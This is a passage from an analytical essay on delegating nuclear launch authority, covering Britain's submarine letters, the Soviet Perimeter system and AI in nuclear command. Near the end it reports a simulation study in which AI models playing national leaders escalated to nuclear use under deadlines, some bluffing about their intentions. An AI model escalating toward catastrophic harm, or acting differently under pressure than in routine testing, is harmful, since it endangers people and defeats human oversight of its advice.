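British submarines complicate Arceneaux's argument. Britain turned down American permissive action links, the electronic locks that keep a weapon from working without a code, and relied on the professionalism of its navy. A captain and crew acting together can therefore fire without a code from London. Without that ability, the letter would be useless once London was gone. Arceneaux's test is ability rather than permission, so this seems to count as delegation in peacetime, the kind he considers prone to accidental and unauthorised use. But nobody is about to overrun a hidden submarine, so its captain has hardly any reason to act early, whereas a commander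 in West Germany or South Korea might have had both the means and a reason.

The National Security Archive argues that presidents approved the American instructions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange. An attack on American forces in Europe seemed one of the most likely ways for a war to begin. A commander there who had lost touch with Washington could strike the forces attacking him but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union, so a battle over Berlin would not have to become an intercontinental war.

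The strength of this argument depends on the alternative. A commander who already has nuclear weapons, is losing a battle and cannot reach the president may use them regardless of his orders, and written limits are then better than none. If the president could instead have kept the weapons locked or in storage, the instructions added an avoidable danger. The Archive itself points out that the 1960 war plan called for massive use of nuclear weapons from the start, and that nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have gone along with a limited nuclear war. The alarm among Johnson's advisers in 1968 also suggests that the limits on the response were still inadequate eight years after Eisenhower finished his revisions.

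No commander is known to have used the authority, but no attack ever tested it, so this is little evidence of how safe it was. Eisenhower could not have avoided the risk by copying the British design. A sealed letter can preserve the power to retaliate because retaliation can wait. It could not have helped an American army in Germany, which needed a decision before its lines broke. For that army, losing contact with the president for three hours would have been almost as bad as his death.

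## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership was dead

Soviet leaders shared Eisenhower's fear that an attack could kill them before they ordered retaliation. Their solution relied more on machines than his did, and on officers of much lower rank. Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. It was a system for launching Soviet nuclear missiles after everyone entitled to give the order was dead. Two Russians who knew the system later said it was also meant to stop those same leaders from launching too soon.

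Soviet planners had more confidence in their missiles than in their chain of command. Around 1970, a government commission recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The launchers needed a launch order to fire, however, and a 2007 Slate article reported that Soviet leaders feared American submarines could destroy Moscow in 13 minutes.

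Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the Strategic Rocket Forces, worked on this problem. In November 1983, he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel under the Urals trying to get a radio signal out of a new command post, according to a tribute by the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii Today (2012). He succeeded, and the next year he was assigned to perfect Perimeter, which was in trouble.

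### From activation to launch

Yarynich later explained the system to Western researchers and journalists. One of them, Nicholas Thompson, went through the main steps in a 2009 interview on KPBS. Together with other accounts, they give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, someone at the top of the government or the military switches the system on. In normal times it is off.
2. Sensors that measure light, radioactivity, ground tremors and air pressure monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
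3. If they register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff, the military's central command.
4. If the link works and no further sign of attack appears for a while, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. Someone who can give orders is presumably still alive.
5. If the link is dead, the power to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
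6. If the officers go ahead, command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order.

The rockets allow an order to reach individual silos when an attack has destroyed the headquarters and cables that would normally carry it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the article that revealed the system to the American public, describes a rehearsal on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights, 40 minutes apart, and took them for an unremarkable test.

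Accounts differ on who could switch Perimeter on. Blair says the General Staff could. Podvig says the national leadership had to approve a "preliminary command", after a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Without this command, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The command also authorised a reserve command post to launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says the General Staff holds the launch codes and can start a missile attack without political approval. If so, Perimeter preserved military control, and the government's approval was a formality.

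### How automatic it was

Blair's 1993 article describes a system in which people do very little. The General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and a small team at a radio station performs some mechanical procedures. The equipment detects the explosions and the break in communications, puts together a launch order and sends it to the command rockets, which fire automatically. The nuclear missiles then launch without help from their crews.

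Ten years later, Blair called the system "semi-automatic". In a 2003 article that Slate quotes, he wrote that it gives one person in a mountain bunker the power to launch the whole arsenal, though that person must still act to launch it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes a single man with a launch button. Hoffman instead describes three duty officers in a spherical concrete bunker, and says that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system but thought it was crazy.

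Former Soviet officials contradicted one another too. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed many of them for a 1995 study, which became public through the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Four of them discussed the Dead Hand:

| Official | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | The system existed and, once activated in a crisis, would launch all missiles automatically |
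| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The Soviets considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev | Arms adviser in the Central Committee | It was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s, but not completely automatic |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

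Surikov's account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's, because in Surikov's, Korobushin argued against a system he later described as deployed. They may have been talking about different designs. A version with officers in a bunker could have gone into service while the fully automatic version was designed but never built, and people have used the name Dead Hand for both.

Soviet documents from the 1980s support this reading. Podvig reports that officials in that decade discussed an automatic mode, which the leadership could activate during a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. These documents deserve more weight than interviews given after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the best guess is that launching always required a human decision.

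According to Podvig, it is still unknown how much freedom the officers had to decide whether to launch. If they had strict orders to launch once the conditions were met, they would have had little to decide. Slate reports that Blair did not expect the person in the bunker to refuse.

### A system to restrain its own leaders

Suppose that Soviet radar reports incoming missiles. The leaders believe they have about ten minutes before they die, but the radar may have picked up a flock of geese. Without a fallback, they must either launch on doubtful evidence or risk never retaliating. With Perimeter, they can switch the system on and wait. Nothing happens if the alarm is false, and if it is real, the Soviet missiles still launch after the leaders die. In the threshold model, Perimeter raises *s* and so favours waiting.

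Yarynich described the system as a buffer against hasty decisions based on unverified warnings. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Russian Thompson quotes, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", since there would be revenge whatever happened. Thompson concluded that Perimeter's purpose was to deter the Soviet Union itself, and that it probably made everyone safer.

Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 RAND paper, that the most important audience for Perimeter may have been Russian commanders, who needed enough confidence in retaliation to accept it in place of a preemptive attack or launch on warning. On this account, Perimeter helped settle an argument inside the Soviet command, because a general who wanted to launch quickly could no longer claim that waiting might make retaliation impossible.

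Soviet early warning had produced such a doubtful alarm on 26 September 1983. Satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to his superiors. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Podvig's description of Soviet procedure suggests that the danger was smaller than in popular accounts, which credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. If Petrov had reported a real attack, the leaders might have issued the preliminary command, but the General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and there would have been none. The alarm alone would not have triggered a launch, though the leaders could have broken with this procedure, especially in such a tense autumn.

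Petrov, an officer who doubted his instruments and could check them, stopped the 1983 alarm. Perimeter had no part in this, because it entered service sixteen months later. The alarm therefore illustrates the problem that Perimeter's defenders say it solved, but is not evidence that the system did so.

### What the secrecy proves

Perimeter's secrecy is often the main argument for the self-restraint theory. A threat of certain retaliation can deter only an enemy who knows about it. The title character of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* makes this point when he learns of a secret Soviet doomsday machine. Yet the Soviet Union told the United States nothing about Perimeter, and George Shultz, the Secretary of State when it entered service, did not know it existed. Secrecy would not have defeated Perimeter's purpose if that purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders, since only they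 needed to know about it.

The secrecy has simpler explanations, which weakens this argument. Thompson mentions two alongside self-restraint. The Soviet government kept almost everything secret, even from its own arms negotiators, and an enemy who knew about Perimeter would have a better chance of disabling or tricking it. Podvig adds that Moscow did not try to explain its other command procedures to Washington, although their emphasis on delay and retaliation might have reassured the Americans.

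The American record also shows that we can infer little from secrecy. The United States kept Eisenhower's predelegation secret for decades too, and nobody concludes from this that its main purpose was to calm American presidents.

Yarynich, one of the main sources for the self-restraint theory, did not think the theory justified keeping Perimeter secret. He told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity", because such a system was useful as a deterrent only if the adversary knew about it. The proposal to notify the adversary before activating the automatic mode also suggests that some Soviet officials wanted to deter Washington. Perimeter could have served both purposes, and different officials may have cared about different ones.

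Russian officials have since used Perimeter's existence as a threat. In 2011 the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it was operational. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, referred to the Dead Hand in a public exchange with Donald Trump, who responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

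### Whether it made anyone wait

The case for self-restraint rests on what a few people said years later. They knew the system well, but people who build a doomsday machine have an obvious reason to remember it as a safety device. Yarynich is a better witness than most, because he later expressed grave doubts about the systems he had helped to perfect and campaigned for taking missiles off high alert. Even so, he could tell researchers what the designers intended, but that doesn't establish what a general secretary would have done with ten minutes left to decide.

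The order of events is also a problem. By Podvig's account, the Soviet Union considered launch on warning around 1970 and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack, about fifteen years before Perimeter was ready to make waiting safer. One reason was that American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force. Another was that geography kept Soviet radars from detecting incoming missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision.

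Then, in the early 1980s, as Perimeter neared completion, the military began preparing to respond faster, even though the system would allow leaders to wait. It hardened its missiles so that they could take off while warheads were still landing nearby. Leaders would still wait for the first explosions, but no longer for the end of the attack. American missiles were becoming more accurate, which may have pushed the Soviets towards a faster response regardless of Perimeter. The system could also still have restrained a leader who was tempted to ignore the plan.

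Danilevich's testimony suggests that the influence may have been in the opposite direction. He said the Soviet Union no longer needed an automatic trigger once it had good early warning and missiles that could launch quickly. In his account, as in the threshold model, fallbacks and fast reactions were substitutes, but the Soviets used speed to avoid depending on the fallback.

Other writers doubt that Moscow ever gave up launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists says Soviet command was built on it. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sees "absolutely no reason" to think it has disappeared from current nuclear strategies. Part of the disagreement may come from translation. Writers often use the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* for launch on warning, but Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet commission overseeing the arms industry, said it meant launching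 after the first warheads had landed but before the attack was over.

Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning, but thinks this would have been extremely risky. Russian doctrine now refers openly to launch on warning. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig points out that this wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. But a government that relied on Perimeter so that it could wait instead of launching on warning would have little need for such wording.

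There is no known crisis in which Perimeter made leaders wait. The closest candidate is January 1995, when Perimeter was ten years old and a Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. The alarm reached a surprisingly high level, and Russia did not retaliate. But Barrett notes that the evidence does not clearly show that top leaders ever believed the rocket was a missile. Nobody has shown that they held back because of Perimeter, and they may have had no reason to fire.

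### When the system responds to a false signal

A fallback that makes it easier for leaders to wait can also start a war by mistake. Blair wrote in 1993 that the risk of Perimeter launching weapons by accident was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. Leaders would activate the system when they expected an attack, and everyone operating it would then be most inclined to read an ambiguous event as an attack.

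The preliminary command that activates Perimeter launches nothing, so the threshold for issuing it is "not prohibitively high", as Podvig puts it. Like Winnefeld's delayed order, it would probably be issued on weaker evidence than a launch would need. Perimeter might therefore be active in many crises that never lead to an attack.

Barrett lists the conditions an accidental launch would need. Perimeter must exist and work, Russian leaders must see a crisis and activate the system, something must produce false evidence of an American nuclear attack, and the operator must let the launch go ahead. His scenario begins with a standoff between Russia and NATO. Russian leaders secretly activate Perimeter while heavy traffic and cyberattacks are disrupting communications. Two days later, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington, and another explodes near Moscow two minutes afterwards.

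The Moscow explosion trips the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters and its radio and television reception. The official in the bunker has felt the blast, and his console shows that every condition for an American attack has been met. He does not know about the explosion near Washington, which might have made him doubt that the United States was responsible. He has an hour to decide whether to launch and cannot learn more.

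This scenario shows that the system's two checks, a confirmed explosion and a dead communications link, aren't independent, because one bomb in the right place can satisfy both. The officers can tell from a dead link that they can't reach Moscow, but not who attacked it. Barrett worries for similar reasons about an attack by a third country such as China, which could combine explosions with strikes on communications.

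He also discusses meteorites, which seem a much smaller danger. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the force of at least a kiloton of TNT, and in October 1990 American satellites initially recorded one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event. If these explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one will happen within 100 kilometres of Moscow only about once in 2,000 years. To mislead Perimeter, such an explosion would also have to coincide with a crisis and a break in communications.

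Even with these risks, Perimeter could be safer than launch on warning. Barrett reports this view, citing a 1995 book by Blair, who seems to have seen both the danger and the possible benefit. Warning systems on both sides have produced false alarms, but no nuclear weapon has ever exploded near Moscow by accident or in a terrorist attack. A response that requires an explosion will therefore face far fewer false signals than one that relies on radar and satellites.

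But this comparison only favours Perimeter if leaders use it in place of launch on warning. If they remain just as ready to fire on a warning as before, Perimeter adds another way for an accidental war to start. The benefit also depends on leaders trusting the system. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective after the United States withdrew from a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Leaders who believed him would again be under pressure to launch early, even if the system still worked.

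### Retaliation without the leaders' judgment

Perimeter meets only part of the definition of a survivable fallback authority. If Podvig is right about the preliminary command, the officers in the bunker would have held their power legitimately, because the country's leaders had granted it. But they would not have had the leaders' ability to judge the situation. Podvig says that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. A crew that knew only that a bomb had gone off and that contact with Moscow was lost would have had little basis for making that choice.

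Petrov was a fairly junior officer too, but he could look for confirmation and call his superiors. A British submarine captain has days to listen, and a letter that may contain instructions not to retaliate. The officers in Barrett's bunker have an hour, and their only equivalent of the letter is the authority to launch.

The Soviet Union did try to protect its political leaders. In the 2003 article, Blair describes two huge bunkers begun in the late 1970s. Yamantau was a wartime shelter for the top leadership under about 3,000 feet of quartz, which turned out to interfere with radio signals from inside the mountain. Kosvinsky, the bunker he links to Perimeter, can transmit through granite to distant missile forces. After an attack, the leaders might have been alive in Yamantau but unable to give orders, while a duty officer in Kosvinsky could have launched the arsenal.

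According to Zheleznyakov, Perimeter would have restrained Soviet leaders by making them certain of revenge. A system could do this without preserving anyone able to identify the attacker, limit the response or negotiate an end to the war. So even if his claim is true, it supports the idea that guaranteed retaliation reduces the pressure to act early, but it is little evidence about whether legitimate human control also has to survive. A government that wants only to be sure of retaliating may find a machine and a few junior officers sufficient.

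Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that countries are more likely to accept risky forms of autonomy when they fear for their second strike. Perimeter fits this argument, since the Soviet Union turned to it because it feared for its command system. The same fear motivates present proposals for automated retaliation. But Soviet leaders apparently refused the fully automatic version even at the height of that fear, and kept a person in the bunker.

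## AI in nuclear command today

A government today could automate much more of nuclear command than the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, from interpreting radar data to choosing a response. Horowitz and colleagues expect a government's willingness to do so to depend largely on whether it thinks its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. They expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation, and states that feel secure to mostly keep their existing human-run systems.

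### Why an insecure state would take the risk

Machines can process warnings and send orders faster than people, but they often fail in situations their designers did not foresee. In a nuclear system, such a failure could start a war. A country that is sure it could retaliate after an attack gains little from saving a few minutes, so it has no good reason to run that risk. Saving time is much more valuable to a country that expects to lose its missiles or its commanders in the first strike. Horowitz and colleagues think such a country might automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, or move towards automated launch.

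Insecurity also changes which mistakes a country fears most. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and as Schelling pointed out, reducing one error on a fixed budget means accepting more of the other. Suppose a country faces 10,000 tense nights, with a real attack on ten of them, and acts on every alarm. It can set its warning system to be cautious or sensitive. The detection rates below are invented. The losses come from the threshold model, which assigns 900 to a missed attack and 100 to acting on a false alarm, and assumes a fallback that prevents 90 percent of the loss from a missed attack.

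| Setting | Real attacks caught | False alarms | Total cost, no fallback | Total cost, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 of 10 | 2 | 4,700 | 650 |
| Sensitive | 9 of 10 | 20 | 2,900 | 2,090 |

The cautious setting is better for the country only if it has a fallback. Otherwise the sensitive setting is better, even though more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

This result depends on false alarms doing fairly little harm. That is reasonable if the country responds to an alarm by dispersing its missiles, but a mistaken launch would probably bring nuclear retaliation and do at least as much harm as a missed attack. If both errors are assigned a loss of 900, the cautious setting does better even without a fallback, with a total loss of 6,300 compared with 18,900. Fear of losing the second strike is therefore a much better reason to automate warnings and alerts than to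 automate launch.

### Evidence from China, Russia and the United States

Chinese officials fear a sudden attack that their sensors would not detect, according to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite. They therefore worry most about missing an attack, while American officials worry first about false alarms. China is also investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise and respond to a disarming strike faster. This fits the hypothesis, but the AI advises officers and does not launch weapons itself.

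The Russian evidence is mainly about Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defences, which Russian leaders fear could help to neutralise their deterrent. The evidence of that fear is clearer than the evidence of automation. One Russian source suggests that the torpedo may use AI to evade pursuers, another analyst expects simple, direct navigation, and there is no evidence that it chooses its own targets. The torpedo would take more than a day and a half to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, and if Russia could not recall it, it would continue towards its target while the two governments tried to end the war.

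The United States has the most secure nuclear forces of the three, and its generals have been the most reluctant to automate them. The Air Force's new B-21 bomber will reportedly be able to fly without a crew. But in 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted people on board, particularly for nuclear missions.

These cases are suggestive, but the three countries differ in many other ways. Horowitz and colleagues mention that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. That motive would produce much the same pattern, and a more secure second strike would not change it. The hypothesis is also hard to test unless someone decides beforehand which kinds of automation count as risky, because secure states do automate when they think it is safe. The United States, for example,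 could reportedly retarget its entire missile force in ten seconds.

### Automation bias

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person exercises judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when one's own evidence contradicts it. In flight-simulator experiments, people who had a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it did not flag and followed its advice even when their training suggested the aircraft might be in danger.

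American soldiers made this kind of mistake early in the Iraq War in 2003, when crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues take their account from studies by John Hawley, who found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units and concluded that the operators had in effect given up control to the machine. Patriot crews now train for such situations.

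People can also trust machines too little. In other experiments, participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed human forecasters. But nuclear commanders may never see a mistake that would make them more cautious. No surprise nuclear attack has happened, so no country has data on what precedes one, and nobody can properly train or test a system to predict one. Years of good performance in peacetime could persuade leaders to trust such a system without showing how it would perform in a crisis.

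The Soviet Union had an early version of this problem with VRYAN, a computer program that was supposed to warn when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears. The program's results then reinforced those fears, and may have seemed more credible because they were numbers.

Better displays could help a little. The Soviet warning system that Petrov doubted in 1983 displayed a "missile strike" when its satellites had measured only a flash. A display that showed only that a flash had been detected would make the operator think about what had caused it. But that takes time, and a country that fears losing its ability to launch a second strike will be the least willing to wait.

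### The proposal for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States also has less and less time to respond to a nuclear attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected and destroy parts of the command system before anyone could respond.

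Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president could decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, select the matching response and order it. This is almost pure preemptive autonomy. The system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, whereas Perimeter waited for signs that the leadership was gone. The proposal also fits the insecurity hypothesis, because Lowther and McGiffin no longer believe the American second strike is secure.

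When the proposal appeared, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described it as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin's own article is more hesitant. They write that the United States "may need" such a system and that AI's failures are "numerous". They accept that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repeated play, as a computer can learn the board game Go. They say they care less about which solution the country chooses than about whether it deals with the loss of decision time.

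In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes both the threat and the remedy. He argues that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long distances, so they give the president more warning, although their targets are harder to predict. Poseidon can threaten ports but not inland targets such as Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but the United States has lived with it for decades.

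He also doubts that a machine would cope with the information available in a war. Go players always know where the pieces are, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and fighting might destroy satellites and communications links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A system that reacts strongly to missing data could start a war by mistake, while one that ignores missing data might do no better than the people it replaced.

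O'Brien does want AI to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Its analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. With software that made the connection sooner, they could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island, that nuclear warheads were probably already there.

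### Would survivable command be enough?

The first alternative Lowther and McGiffin consider is a stronger second strike, for example by moving land-based missiles out of silos and onto roads and railways. They object that the first strike would kill many Americans, might kill the leadership, and would damage the country's weapons and communications. The first objection applies equally to their automated system, because firing back does not stop warheads already in flight. The other objections are serious, but they support protecting leaders, weapons and communications.

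An automated system also needs protection from attack. A computer cannot order retaliation without working sensors and a link to the nuclear missiles, and the cruise missiles that Lowther and McGiffin fear could destroy both without being detected. To be sure of retaliating, the system would have to fire before it was hit, as would a president who feared losing the ability to retaliate. Automating the decision speeds up the response but does not remove this use-or-lose pressure, which a command system that could survive the attack would relieve.

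O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure, British-style letters of last resort on American submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. A president with six minutes' warning might not reach the aircraft, so refuelling is useful mainly if the president is already in the air. The letters would still predelegate authority, but to a captain with days to look for evidence. Successors in separate places, whom the forces could reach and recognise, would come closest to solving the problem, because one of them could assess the attack that had actually happened.

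None of this would save missiles in their silos. A government determined to fire those missiles before they are destroyed would still have to act quickly, even if its command could survive an attack. How much this matters depends on the rest of the force, especially the submarines. Some analysts fear that AI and swarms of sea drones will make submarines easy to find. Horowitz and colleagues are sceptical, because small drones have short-range sensors and communicate poorly underwater, and an attacker would have to find, track and hit every submarine at nearly the same time. But they warn that leaders who wrongly believe their forces are exposed may still raise alert levels or delegate launch authority.

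Some automation would strengthen a human fallback. Uncrewed aircraft could relay messages if satellites failed, and networks could automatically reroute traffic around damaged sites. With better links, a surviving successor could reach the forces and would have less reason to let software decide. A state that fears losing its second strike may therefore automate its communications, which is much safer than automating its launch decision.

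### Automating a threat

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver knows he must now swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could similarly convince an opponent that the leader can no longer back down.

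Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea on British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Everyone first read a version in which he did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which he threatened to launch at least one at NATO countries if they ignored the warning. Putin either kept the launch decision or handed it to an AI system that would launch automatically. In both cases, respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

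The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of Members of Parliament. Each member of the public saw only one of the explicit threats, while the MPs saw both in random order. For the second and third samples, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Removing it made an effect harder to find.

| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect of automation on willingness to defy the threat |
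|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant | About 9 points fewer supported defying it |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first sample, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat, and support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automating the threat had a further effect on the public. They also thought it made an accidental launch more likely, by about 13 points in the first sample. Automation did not significantly change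 the MPs' estimates of the risk of deliberate use or of an accident, but they were somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they couldn't bargain with, or thought it gave them a better excuse for backing down, but the experiment does not show which. The experiment also makes the threat more believable than it might be in practice, since respondents were told the system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove, because an opponent cannot see what software will do. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window.

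This coercive motive differs from the fear of losing control. A leader who fears being killed needs to ensure that a response will still follow, and a trusted successor may be enough. A leader making an automated threat needs the opponent to believe that nobody will stop the launch, so a successor with the power to cancel it would weaken the threat. Better fallback authority could therefore reduce the defensive reason to automate without affecting the coercive one.

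### How AI models behaved under deadlines

A system that gives good advice in calm conditions may behave differently when time is short. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer ones have since replaced. On each turn, each player announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 450 meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options, not their scores.

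Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2 changed the most, with a median peak score of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of games without a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of eight with deadlines.

The deadlines did not make every model more aggressive. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions, and its win rate fell from 100 to 33 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. It had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other.

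In the game where GPT-5.2 chose 725, it had mostly held back until turn 19, just before the deadline. Gemini, its opponent, predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it did. A general who had watched an AI adviser through years of peacetime exercises could likewise be wrong to expect the same behavior in a crisis.

The results are weaker evidence about deadlines in general. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of scenarios that also differed in other ways, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Twelve games is also a small sample. A loss at the deadline was final, so a losing player had little reason to hold anything back. The games put players under strong use-or-lose pressure, with no guaranteed way to recover afterwards. Comparing them with games in which the loser could recover would show whether a fallback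 made the models more patient.

### What promises of human control leave open

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Schwartz and Horowitz do not list one from Russia. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp call China's agreement "a valuable first step" but describe progress among nuclear states as modest. They say that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon as of June 2026. Some work continued, for example on protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack, but the Pentagon mainly focused on using AI for intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work.

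Other writers describe a much faster change, partly because they count more uses of AI as nuclear. An analyst who uses AI to interpret satellite images may be doing conventional intelligence work, but a president could rely on the result in a nuclear crisis. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find threats that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. If the software works, it will reduce false alarms, which would make it easier to wait before responding. But judging whether a launch is a threat is harder than recognising one, and Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context to make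 that judgement.

Isabelle Williams argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that, because of these supporting uses, a promise of human control is not enough. A president may make the final decision but depend on AI for the warning, the interpretation and the list of options, with too little time to check any of them. Williams wants every nuclear state to hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that weapons could go off by accident, by mistake or without permission. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but AI may make both assumptions false. Developers of the most advanced models also generally know little about nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials know little about the models.

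Such a review could find a faulty link or an operator who never questions the software, but it cannot settle what a promise of human control means. Governments have not defined it. Daryl Kimball complains in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there are no agreed definitions and no means of holding anyone to account. Under a loose definition, even the system that Lowther and McGiffin propose might count as being under human control because a president would have approved every response beforehand, although no human would have judged the actual attack.

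The promise is least clear when the human's communications fail. Forces that have lost contact could do nothing until someone restores it. This is safest against accidents, but it rewards an enemy for cutting the link. They could instead follow earlier instructions, which brings back all the problems of predelegation. Or they could take orders from a successor, if one is alive and they can reach and recognise that person.

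An uncrewed aircraft carrying nuclear weapons would make this choice unavoidable, because nobody on board could take over. Its designers could program it to return home when it loses contact, but Horowitz and colleagues note that this would not always guarantee control. An American RQ-170 drone crashed in Iran in 2011, and Iran obtained sensitive technology. Removing the radio link would make the aircraft harder to hack, but then nobody could call it back.

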